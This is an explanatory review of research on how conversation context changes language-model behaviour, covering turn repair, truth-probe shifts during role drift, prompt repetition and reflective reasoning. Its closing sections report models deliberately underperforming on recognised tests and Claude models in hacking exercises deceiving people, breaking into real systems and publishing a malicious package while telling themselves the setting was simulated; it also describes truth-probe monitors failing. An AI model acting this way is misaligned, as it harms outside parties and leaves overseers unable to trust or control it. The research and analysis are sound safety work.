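Li and colleagues then selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the whole instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. With about six attempts per conversation, some would have succeeded by luck, but for Qwen3-14B the edits produced larger gains than replaying the conversations unedited. In many failed conversations, the harm seems to come from particular replies, so deleting every reply would also remove good work.

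### Finding the turn that went wrong

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that finds a faulty step and repairs only that step. The paper tests it mainly on Twenty Questions, where a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a target from a list. After each answer, the model crosses off the candidates that no longer fit. If it misreads one answer and crosses off the true target, no later question will bring the target back.

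Loci starts work when the user rejects a guess. For each candidate, it considers which of the earlier steps would have been wrong if that candidate were the target. The probability that step $i$ crossed off the true target is

$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that candidate $x$ is the target, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if step $i$ kept $x$ and 0 if it ruled $x$ out. Suppose the user has just rejected "eagle", and the remaining candidates, a penguin, an ostrich and a bat, are equally likely. The step "it can fly" ruled out the penguin and the ostrich, so its score is two thirds. The step "it is a bird" ruled out only the bat, so its score is one third. Loci takes the step with the highest score and, depending on that score, deletes the step, asks the user to confirm it, or changes nothing.

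In games where Llama-3.1-8B made its own mistakes, Loci took an average of 8.1 further exchanges to reach the target after a failed guess, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent steps first and 41.8 for starting again. Across four topics, Loci took 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative. Its advantage was smaller in dialogues about bookings and similar tasks, where it took 2.6 exchanges and starting again took 3.2.

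Llama was not good at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took considerably longer when it chose which steps to check, and using Loci's choices instead cut the number of exchanges by 41%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misreading that caused the error may also distort the model's diagnosis of it.

Starting again in these games discards the user's answers along with the model's mistakes. For ordinary chats, Laban and colleagues recommend a restart that loses less, in which the user asks the model to gather everything they have told it and pastes the result into a new conversation. This keeps the user's information and leaves out most of the model's guesses.

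Loci works only if someone can list everything the user might want, if the user's goal stays the same, and if the user says when a guess is wrong. The simulated user in the 2025 experiment didn't object to wrong guesses, so Loci would have had nothing to react to. A separate program makes the revisions by editing a record of what the model has concluded, so the experiments show how much a well-placed revision can save but don't show a model making one unaided.

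## Does a long conversation change what a model treats as true?

A conversation can also change a model's answers even when nobody has corrected them. Suppose a user spends an hour talking to a chatbot about the spiritual power of chakras, and the chatbot goes along with it. If she then asks whether opening a chakra can cure an infection, it might say yes, although it would have said no an hour earlier. Its internal states might now represent that answer as true, or they might still represent it as false.

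In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in what Gemma 3 27B treats as true over a long conversation.

### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers started with general yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if it had already answered, and recorded its internal state at the answer. This gave them a state for both the true and the false answer to each question, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

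They then trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the non-factual ones. The probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe's score measures how far a state lies along it. To summarise a set of questions $Q$, the researchers calculated a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q_i\in Q}\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

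Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −0.5 and 1.5, it adds −2. A negative margin means that, overall, the false answers score as more factual than the true ones.

### Opposite day

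In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then answers two example questions wrongly. After these three turns, the margin for new science questions was negative. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also flipped.

Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly during the game, far below chance, so it must still have had information about the right answers. This makes it unlikely that the model now treated falsehoods as true. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect which answer suited the situation, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true one.

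They therefore retrained the probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would now misclassify many of the training examples, so the probe had to use one that still tracked the truth when the game reversed the answers. The main results below use this retrained probe. Retraining doesn't rule out every confusion of this kind, since opposite day is only one situation in which the expected answer and the true one differ.

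### Two conversations

The researchers then used two longer conversations. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers put both into its context as if it had. They stopped each conversation at various points and added a question, paired with each of the question's two answers.

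For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative in both cases. Gemma's own answers changed as well, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
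| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than those on machine consciousness, because people disagree about that question and the researchers had to count one side as factual. The stability of the general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well the probe handled general questions after these same conversations. But the pattern was much the same in the other layers where factuality could be read, which begin about a third of the way up the model.

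The flip also happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the side assigned to Gemma changed.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story the user had asked for, about a civilisation inside the sun, hardly changed the margin for questions about it. A story about a language model that gains consciousness, and has the same name as the model under test, had a somewhat larger effect.

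The researchers also added a final turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved much closer to the true answers but did not fully recover. Oddly, the margin for general facts got worse, although Gemma still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

The flip was weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Size itself may be the cause, or the smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation.

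All of these measurements used new questions, so they show that earlier text affects how the model reads later text, not that the model reinterprets the earlier text. The added review comes closest to testing reinterpretation because it changes how the earlier replies should be taken, but the test questions were about chakras rather than those replies. A direct test would be to ask the model, before and after the review, whether a particular earlier reply was accurate.

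### What models say and do

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues studied only behaviour, but in more models and with longer contexts. They asked a model for its position, had it talk or read for a while, and asked again.

Pairs of models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. Over ten rounds, either the two models debated a question or one tried to persuade the other. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

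The changes these figures count aren't necessarily mistakes. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. Claude tended to refuse the unsafe requests and argue that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards caution.

For the reading test, the models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes mostly followed the politics of the text. GPT-5's answers moved by a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts, and by 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive texts. Many of its changes must therefore have cancelled each other out, and some may just be the variation that comes from asking a model the same question twice.

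Geng and colleagues also checked whether the effect came from passages that dealt with the question. They used a smaller set of ten questions on which Grok 4's answers changed much more easily, and conservative texts changed 90% of them. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest to the question's topic, the figure stayed between 83% and 90%. When they kept only the ten closest sentences, it was 77%. Either the relevant passages or the rest of the book was apparently enough to change most of Grok 4's answers.

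The models' stated views and their choices often changed by different amounts. The researchers measured behaviour by giving a model a task in which its choice implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After persuasion with facts, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases and its choice in 43.3%. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated view in 24.9% of cases and its choice in 40.0%. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Asking a model whether it has changed its mind is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

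AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary that Geng wrote for a general audience, adds that more capable models often shift more, in line with the results for the different sizes of Gemma. (Its opening describes Grok 4 as having been trained on conservative philosophy. In the study, the model only had the text in its context.)

### A role, a kind of text or a belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its states adapt to the role. The debate is their best evidence. If Gemma had come to believe it was conscious, it's hard to see why it would stop believing this at the other speaker's turn and start again one message later. Replayed scripts also fit this explanation, since they give the model a part to continue whether or not it wrote the earlier lines.

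Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer questions as 275 different characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the models' average internal states in these roles with those during ordinary answers. The difference gave them a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. The models stayed close to that character during coding and practical questions, but moved away from it when users asked the models about their own nature or were in emotional distress.

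The consciousness conversation is of this kind. When Lu and colleagues pushed the states far from the assistant end, the models' output often became mystical and theatrical, much like that of a chatbot that calls itself a god. But Lampinen and colleagues didn't measure this direction in their conversations, so the connection is a guess.

On a second explanation, the model infers what kind of text it is reading and continues accordingly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, state this as a formula:

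$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is a concept the model has learned, such as a certain personality, $c'$ stands for everything else, and $x$ is the context. The first term on the right describes how likely the personality was to begin with, and the second how much better the context fits it than the alternatives. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each exchange doubles them. The probability of the personality is 3% after five exchanges, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The evidence builds up steadily, but the behaviour changes quite suddenly. (In real models, later examples count for less than earlier ones, and the researchers' full model allows for this.)

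The account was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 example answers in the style of personas such as a narcissist. Its predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

This explanation is compatible with the first one, because what the model infers may well be a role. It also accounts for two results. A book can shift a model's politics even without the book's most relevant sentences, because the tone of the rest is evidence about the kind of text. A story has little effect because the request for a story already explains the strange claims in it.

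In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that role-play can have little effect on what a model internally represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested false statements that people of the time accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Given a description of the character, the model identified itself as that person every time. Yet a probe for truth scored the era's false beliefs only slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics.

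That seems to contradict the results from Gemma, but the two set-ups differ. The description makes Llama's role explicit, much as a request for a story makes it clear that the text will be fiction, and it doesn't have Llama make claims about the aether. In the chakra conversation, the role builds up through the model's own earlier statements on the topic of the questions. If this difference explains the results, a role changes the states much only when it builds up in this way. The studies also used different models and probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

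The third explanation is that the model changes its belief. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a belief in a language model. Sturgeon and colleagues test for belief by checking whether the model defends a claim when questioned and whether it uses the claim in further reasoning. A Llama model that they had fine-tuned on answers in character defended the false beliefs of its character's era only 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. A model that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples defended its falsehoods 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time, and its scores on the truth probe had also moved much further. So training can produce something closer to a change of belief. Lampinen and colleagues didn't run such tests on Gemma after the chakra conversation, and they would be an obvious next step.

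We would also expect a belief to respond to reasons. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 correctly, and then varied the user's next message. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, 77 of the 119 right answers became wrong. When the user stated the correct answer, 57 of the 81 wrong answers became right. When the user said only that the model was wrong, 71 right answers became wrong and just 12 wrong answers became right. The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user supplied, which looks more like compliance than reassessment.

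Newer models can be more selective about when they change an answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often treats disagreement as a request to check its work. Even when the user sounded certain, the model was 45.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

On balance, the evidence favours the first two explanations for Gemma's flips. They explain the speed of the swings and the weak effect of stories, while a change of belief explains neither. The cause of the shifts that Geng and colleagues found is less certain, because they didn't look at internal states and a good argument ought to change some answers.

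### The consequences for probes

Researchers have hoped to use truth probes as lie detectors. A monitor would apply a probe to a model's internal states during a conversation and flag any answer that the probe classifies as false. After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, but its false answers lay towards the "factual" end of the probe's direction, so a monitor built on this probe would not have flagged them. A probe for harmful content could fail in a similar way if the context makes the content look harmless.

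Lampinen and colleagues saw the same problem with probes built using Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels showing which answers are true. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than guessing, even on general facts.

Tran shows that a probe can become less accurate in a much shorter exchange. Tran trained a probe to separate right from wrong first answers in Qwen2.5-7B, then kept it fixed. It scored a right answer above a wrong one about 85% of the time at first, but only 65% of the time after the user had argued for a wrong answer. When the user only asked the model to answer again and it repeated a mistake, the score for the mistake went up. In this model, the probe seems to track the answer the model sticks to. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, but four other models didn't show it reliably, so probes may not always fail this way.

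A long conversation can also change the effect of steering, which means pushing a model's states along a direction. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more inclined to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same push made it more inclined to say "no" after the chakra conversation, but worked as usual after the consciousness conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the context. Evidently, we can't infer the effect of a push in one long conversation from its effect in another.

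Lubana and colleagues argue that the standard tools for extracting components don't account for how much each state depends on earlier ones, and that the tools' trouble with garden-path sentences is part of this wider problem. In the models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in a token's state. Describing the states also took more dimensions as the text went on, whereas the standard tools assume that roughly the same number of components is enough at every point.

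Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

$$x_t=x_{p,t}+x_{n,t}$$

The first part, $x_{p,t}$, is predictable from the earlier states, and the second, $x_{n,t}$, is what the current token adds. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly as the conversation went on. The components from standard tools fluctuated much more. Separating out the predictable part might make it easier to recognise a factuality direction that depends on the role a model is playing, but Lubana and colleagues didn't test this. Their method also doesn't establish that a component keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation, which did not hold in Gemma.

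Another approach is to account for roles when training the probe. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer as honest and deceptive characters, such as a fact-checker and a spin doctor. They then trained deception probes using only the main directions that separated these characters. These probes usually transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on the full states, though they sometimes did worse on the kind of data they had been trained on. The datasets didn't include a conversation that gradually draws the model into a role, so it isn't known whether these probes would have caught the chakra answers.

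## Does reading the prompt a second time help?

Later text can't change the state of an earlier word, but a user can partly get around this by giving the model the same text twice. Every word in the second copy comes after the entire first copy, so the model can use the full text when it computes that word's new state.

Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model first reads the names, it has no information about the question. When it reads them again, the question has already appeared once. In this table, each row is a part of the doubled prompt, and the columns show what its tokens can attend to:

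| | First list | First question | Second list | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | earlier names | – | – | – |
| First question | all | earlier words | – | – |
| Second list | all | all | earlier names | – |
| Second question | all | all | all | earlier words |

The gain, if there is one, should come from the third row.

### What the second copy's states contain

The mask allows the second copy to use the later words, but the model might not do so. Springer, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) with sentences that begin alike and end differently, such as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". They gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice and averaged the states of only the opening words in the second copy. These averages were usually more similar when the endings of two sentences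 agreed in meaning than when they differed. Since the openings were the same, the difference must have come from the endings.

They then had the model's states decide which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The second copy helped when the sentences began alike. When the openings already told the sentences apart, a single reading did well too, which is what one would expect if the second copy's advantage lies in the later words. (A single reading may also have left little room for improvement there.)

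### Seventy tests without reasoning

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) measured how repeating the prompt affects answers. The researchers tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Five of the seven benchmarks were standard sets of science, general knowledge and maths questions. The researchers designed the other two, including the task with the 50 names, to demonstrate the method's benefits. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, which makes ten set-ups per model and 70 tests in all.

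Without written reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold was lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm per test, but if repetition did nothing, only about seven tests would show a significant difference, and roughly half of those would be losses. Gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the account predicts, because the model first reads the options without knowing the question. The most striking result was on the list of names, where the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%.

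To check whether a longer prompt was enough, the researchers padded the original with full stops to the same length. That didn't help.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, most of the benefit disappeared. Repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They expected this, because written reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt, so those words come after the whole prompt even when it is given only once.

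Other researchers have since counted how often this happens. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect restatements. They found one at the start of 71% to 86% of solutions to school maths problems, depending on which of three open reasoning models wrote them. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports that when seven models were given prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 20% to 44% of the three-token sequences in their reasoning also appeared in the prompt. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, since a solution has to mention the quantities it works with.

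Hao and colleagues also cut failed solutions off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again". With these words, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 26% of the problems instead of 16%, and Qwen3-8B solved 29% instead of 21%. A version of Qwen3-8B without training in reasoning stayed at 11%. The comparison runs had no added phrase, so a different interruption might have helped as well.

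If repetition is redundant because models restate the prompt, it should still help with material they can't restate, such as a picture. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a question about it, then repeated both. This helped about as much with written reasoning as without it, while repeating only the question helped less when the models reasoned. The gains were modest. GPT-5.4 mini's average score over 12 benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 72.6, Gemini 3 Flash's from 84.1 to 85.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 68.3 to 69.5.

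Repeating the prompt can also hurt performance. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found that it raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5% but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

### More than two copies

Some tasks require a label for every word, for instance whether it names a person or a place. In "Jordan signed the treaty, as did its neighbours", only the later words show that Jordan is a country. A model that reads left to right has to label "Jordan" before it sees those words, unless it reads the sentence again. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) therefore gives the model the sentence twice and takes labels only from the second copy.

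Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned seven open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four labelling tasks, repeating each sentence up to eight extra times. The first extra copy improved scores the most. Further copies usually helped a little more until scores levelled off at two to four extra copies. After that, the two smallest models tended to get worse. In 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best method used more than one extra copy.

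These further gains need some explanation. With $k$ copies, the proportion of attention between copies that runs from a word to a complete earlier copy, counted in blocks, is

$$\frac{k(k-1)/2}{k(k+1)/2}=\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

That is a third with two copies and two thirds with five. But a word in the second copy can already attend to the entire sentence, so a third copy makes no new text available. Kukić and colleagues suggest that additional copies let the model do more processing on each word, and that it needs fine-tuning to use this extra processing.

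Repetition also outperformed removing the causal mask, which likewise gives each word access to the whole sentence. The difference was small in Mistral-7B (83.8 points against 83.3) but larger in Qwen3-1.7B (79.7 against 75.4). This might be a further sign of extra processing, or models trained with the mask might adapt badly to losing it.

Repeated text can affect a model's output in ways that have little to do with reading it better. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing up to 30 copies of a single word. In the three models tested for this, the probability that the word would come next rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a new sentence followed, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", more copies eventually made the word less likely to complete it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability fell from 22% after three copies to 6.5%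 after 30.

Wang reports this drop in probability for all 13 models, but that count comes from comparing each word's highest probability with its probability after 30 copies, so the drop can't be negative. Better evidence is that the average curve turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Thirty copies of one word are very different from two copies of a prompt, and most of the curves were still rising after the first copy. But the result shows that the effect of repetition depends on where in the text one measures it.

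### Extra computation

Repeating the prompt gives the model more tokens at which to compute before it answers, and those might help whatever they contain. An improvement from a second copy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model extracted too little from the early text the first time.

The padding test by Leviathan and colleagues is weaker evidence against this than it seems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from meaningless filler before their answers. Such models may be unable to use full stops for computation but still able to use a second copy of the problem.

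Newer models can use filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. On 907 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained five copies of the problem. It improved just as much when the problem appeared once and the prompt then counted from 1 to 300, or continued with 300 words of dummy Latin. Announcing filler without supplying it had almost no effect (45.8%), so the tokens themselves made the difference. On generated arithmetic problems, the models diverged:

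| Percentage correct | Problem once | Ten copies | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

Extra computation could account for nearly all of Opus's gain but not GPT-5.2's, at least if the computation is on arbitrary tokens. Gemini's fall is probably due to a disturbance specific to this task, since it gained about seven points from either method on the competition problems. Arithmetic is also a poor test of rereading, because the end of a long sum doesn't change the value of its first bracket. Even the benefit of the copies may therefore come mostly from extra computation.

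Filler is not a clean control either, because it comes after the problem and can draw on all of it. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 attend to the question, and the answer then attends to the filler. Adding filler reduced the answer's direct attention to the question from a peak of 15.8% to 3–4% at the same layer. Zhang and colleagues placed a block with no relevant content, such as an image of visual noise, after a picture and a question, and let the answer draw only on that block. Accuracy was up to 41 points higher than with no block. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when they stopped the block from attending to the picture and the question. Filler therefore gives a model extra positions in which to process the whole prompt, but it doesn't supply new states for the early words. Comparing copies with filler can isolate only the value of those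 new states.

### Easier retrieval

A second copy might also make details easier to find. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest evidence that this matters. It compares putting a question before an image with putting it after. With the question first, the model can use it while processing the image, and its states for the image did shift towards the question. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B did worse in this order, getting 27.0% of question groups entirely right, compared with 35.1% when the question came after the image.

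When the researchers then blocked the answer's direct attention to the question, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points if the question came last but didn't fall at all if it came first, so the model had not been using that direct attention in the question-first case. Putting the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss. Processing the image with access to the question is therefore not enough if the question is then too far from the answer.

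Distance can't explain the gain from repeating a whole prompt, though, because the last copy is exactly as far from the answer as the single copy was. Two copies might still help by giving the model two chances to find a detail, or by giving the important words more weight. Widjaja and colleagues kept most of the benefit in Qwen2.5-3B (68.3%, against 68.5% for full repetition) by repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict, after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens". This result is at least as consistent with emphasis as with a second reading.

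### Changing the states without adding text

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) separates these explanations better than the other studies here. Ok and Lee gave 21 open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, a passage and a multiple-choice question about it. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first, but 54.5% when it came after the question and options, about the same as with no passage.

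The models could recite the options equally well in both orders, so they hadn't lost them. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, but that gain could also have come from the extra tokens or from the options being closer to the answer. To rule these out, the researchers used activation patching. They kept the options before the passage, added no text, and replaced the options' states in the middle and later layers with states from a run in which the passage came first. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Neither the number of tokens nor the position of the options had changed, so the gain must have come from what the new states contained.

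Those states may have contained the model's choice as well as a better reading of the options, because in the other run the model had already seen everything it needed to choose. Ok and Lee also tried the reverse, stopping the options from attending to the passage when the passage came first. Accuracy dropped to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the unfavourable order, so blocking attention must have disrupted the models in other ways too.

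A stricter test of repetition itself would keep both copies of the prompt but block each word in the second copy from attending to the words that come after it in the first. This would remove the early words' access to later ones while leaving the amount of text and the number of chances to find a detail almost unchanged. If the gain from repetition disappeared, it would show that the model had not fully processed the early text the first time because it lacked the later context.

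Even then, an incomplete interpretation is a milder problem than a wrong one. The models lacked the passage when they first read the options in these prompts, but they had not misinterpreted them. A garden-path sentence given twice would be a harder case. The second "deer" comes after the first "ran", so its state can reflect the right structure from the start. But the first "deer" is still in the context, and Ding's patching experiments suggest that the model would still use it when processing later text.

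## When a model reasons in writing, does it reconsider the prompt?

Written reasoning often restates parts of the prompt, but a model can restate a prompt without questioning it. Given the two messages about Anna, a model might write, "Anna leaves on Friday, the surgeon is happy and it should be small, so lunch at the office on Thursday." This uses both messages but still assumes that Anna is leaving a job. Another model might question that assumption and write, "Why is the user telling me about a surgeon? Maybe Anna isn't leaving a job at all."

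The second model is reasoning reflectively about the prompt. It treats the prompt as an object and asks what it is for, or whether it is what it seems. To count as reflective reasoning, the answer also has to affect what the model does. Three tests can help to establish this:

1. Does the text mention a new reading? Here it does, in the remark about Anna's job.
2. Does the behaviour follow it? The plan should now suit someone on crutches.
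3. Does the behaviour change when the text does? Researchers can delete the remark, or replace it with "So Anna is retiring", and let the model continue from there.

The third test is the hardest to interpret. If the plan stays the same after the deletion, the model may have reached the new reading without needing to write it down. If the plan changes, the model does act on its written reasoning, but it might act on any sentence put there, including one it would never have written itself.

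### Noticing that a scenario is a test

A model's written reasoning sometimes raises the possibility that the prompt is a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It is the subject of *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for measuring it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance under one heading. The two are linked because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could do badly on purpose.

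A model may recognise a test when somebody asks, but reflective reasoning also requires it to raise the question itself and act on the answer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments in which models did both. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going beyond the limits of its task. Another AI system simulated the model's environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

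In every harmful run, the model appeared to regard the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people or systems it met to be bots or actors. The environment was a simulation, so the models had noticed something true that the scenario was meant to hide. Anthropic suggests that the simulated people may have revealed this by writing like language models.

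These runs pass the first test and seem to pass the second. But the models' conclusion that nothing was real may not be why they caused harm. A model determined to finish its task might also adopt that conclusion because it makes the next step acceptable. These two explanations are hard to tell apart when the surroundings really are simulated. A better case would have a prompt that describes a simulation and surroundings that turn out to be real.

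### When the surroundings turn out to be real

Anthropic had created such cases by accident. In four incidents, Claude models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden information on a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. At first they had good reason to think that everything was simulated, but they came across more and more evidence that it wasn't. A careful reader would have gone back to the instructions and concluded that the instructions were wrong.

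Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models regularly wrote in their reasoning. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

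The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as a sign of a real system for only three of its actions, or 1%. For 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't address the question. In one of the three cases, the model wrote that a website's protections looked like those of the real internet. At the next step it noted that its plan would be wrong if the site were real, then wrote that it was fairly confident the site was simulated.

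The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it. But Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By about the 250th of 1,881 actions, only about 15% did, although evidence of a real system had kept accumulating. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but its earlier reasoning and actions seem to have made it less likely to do so.

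Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when a line in the output stated that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

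A second model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, came closer to reflective reasoning. It wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had reached was real, and it ran experiments to find out. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It had counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model that saw the same observations one at a time counted 66%. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A model can therefore reconsider explicitly and at length and still favour the answer that lets it continue its task.

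Much later, the research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The researchers also tried putting a statement at the start of the model's reasoning:

| Statement placed in the reasoning | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
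| A neutral statement | 14% |
| The surroundings are simulated | 0% |
| The surroundings are real | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence on the third test, since the model's behaviour depended on what its reasoning stated. It also seems to conflict with the result for Mythos 5, which often wrote that a system might be real and went ahead anyway. The results may differ because Mythos 5's statements were usually less definite. It too mostly stopped once the transcript left no doubt that the system was real. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models at different points in different runs.

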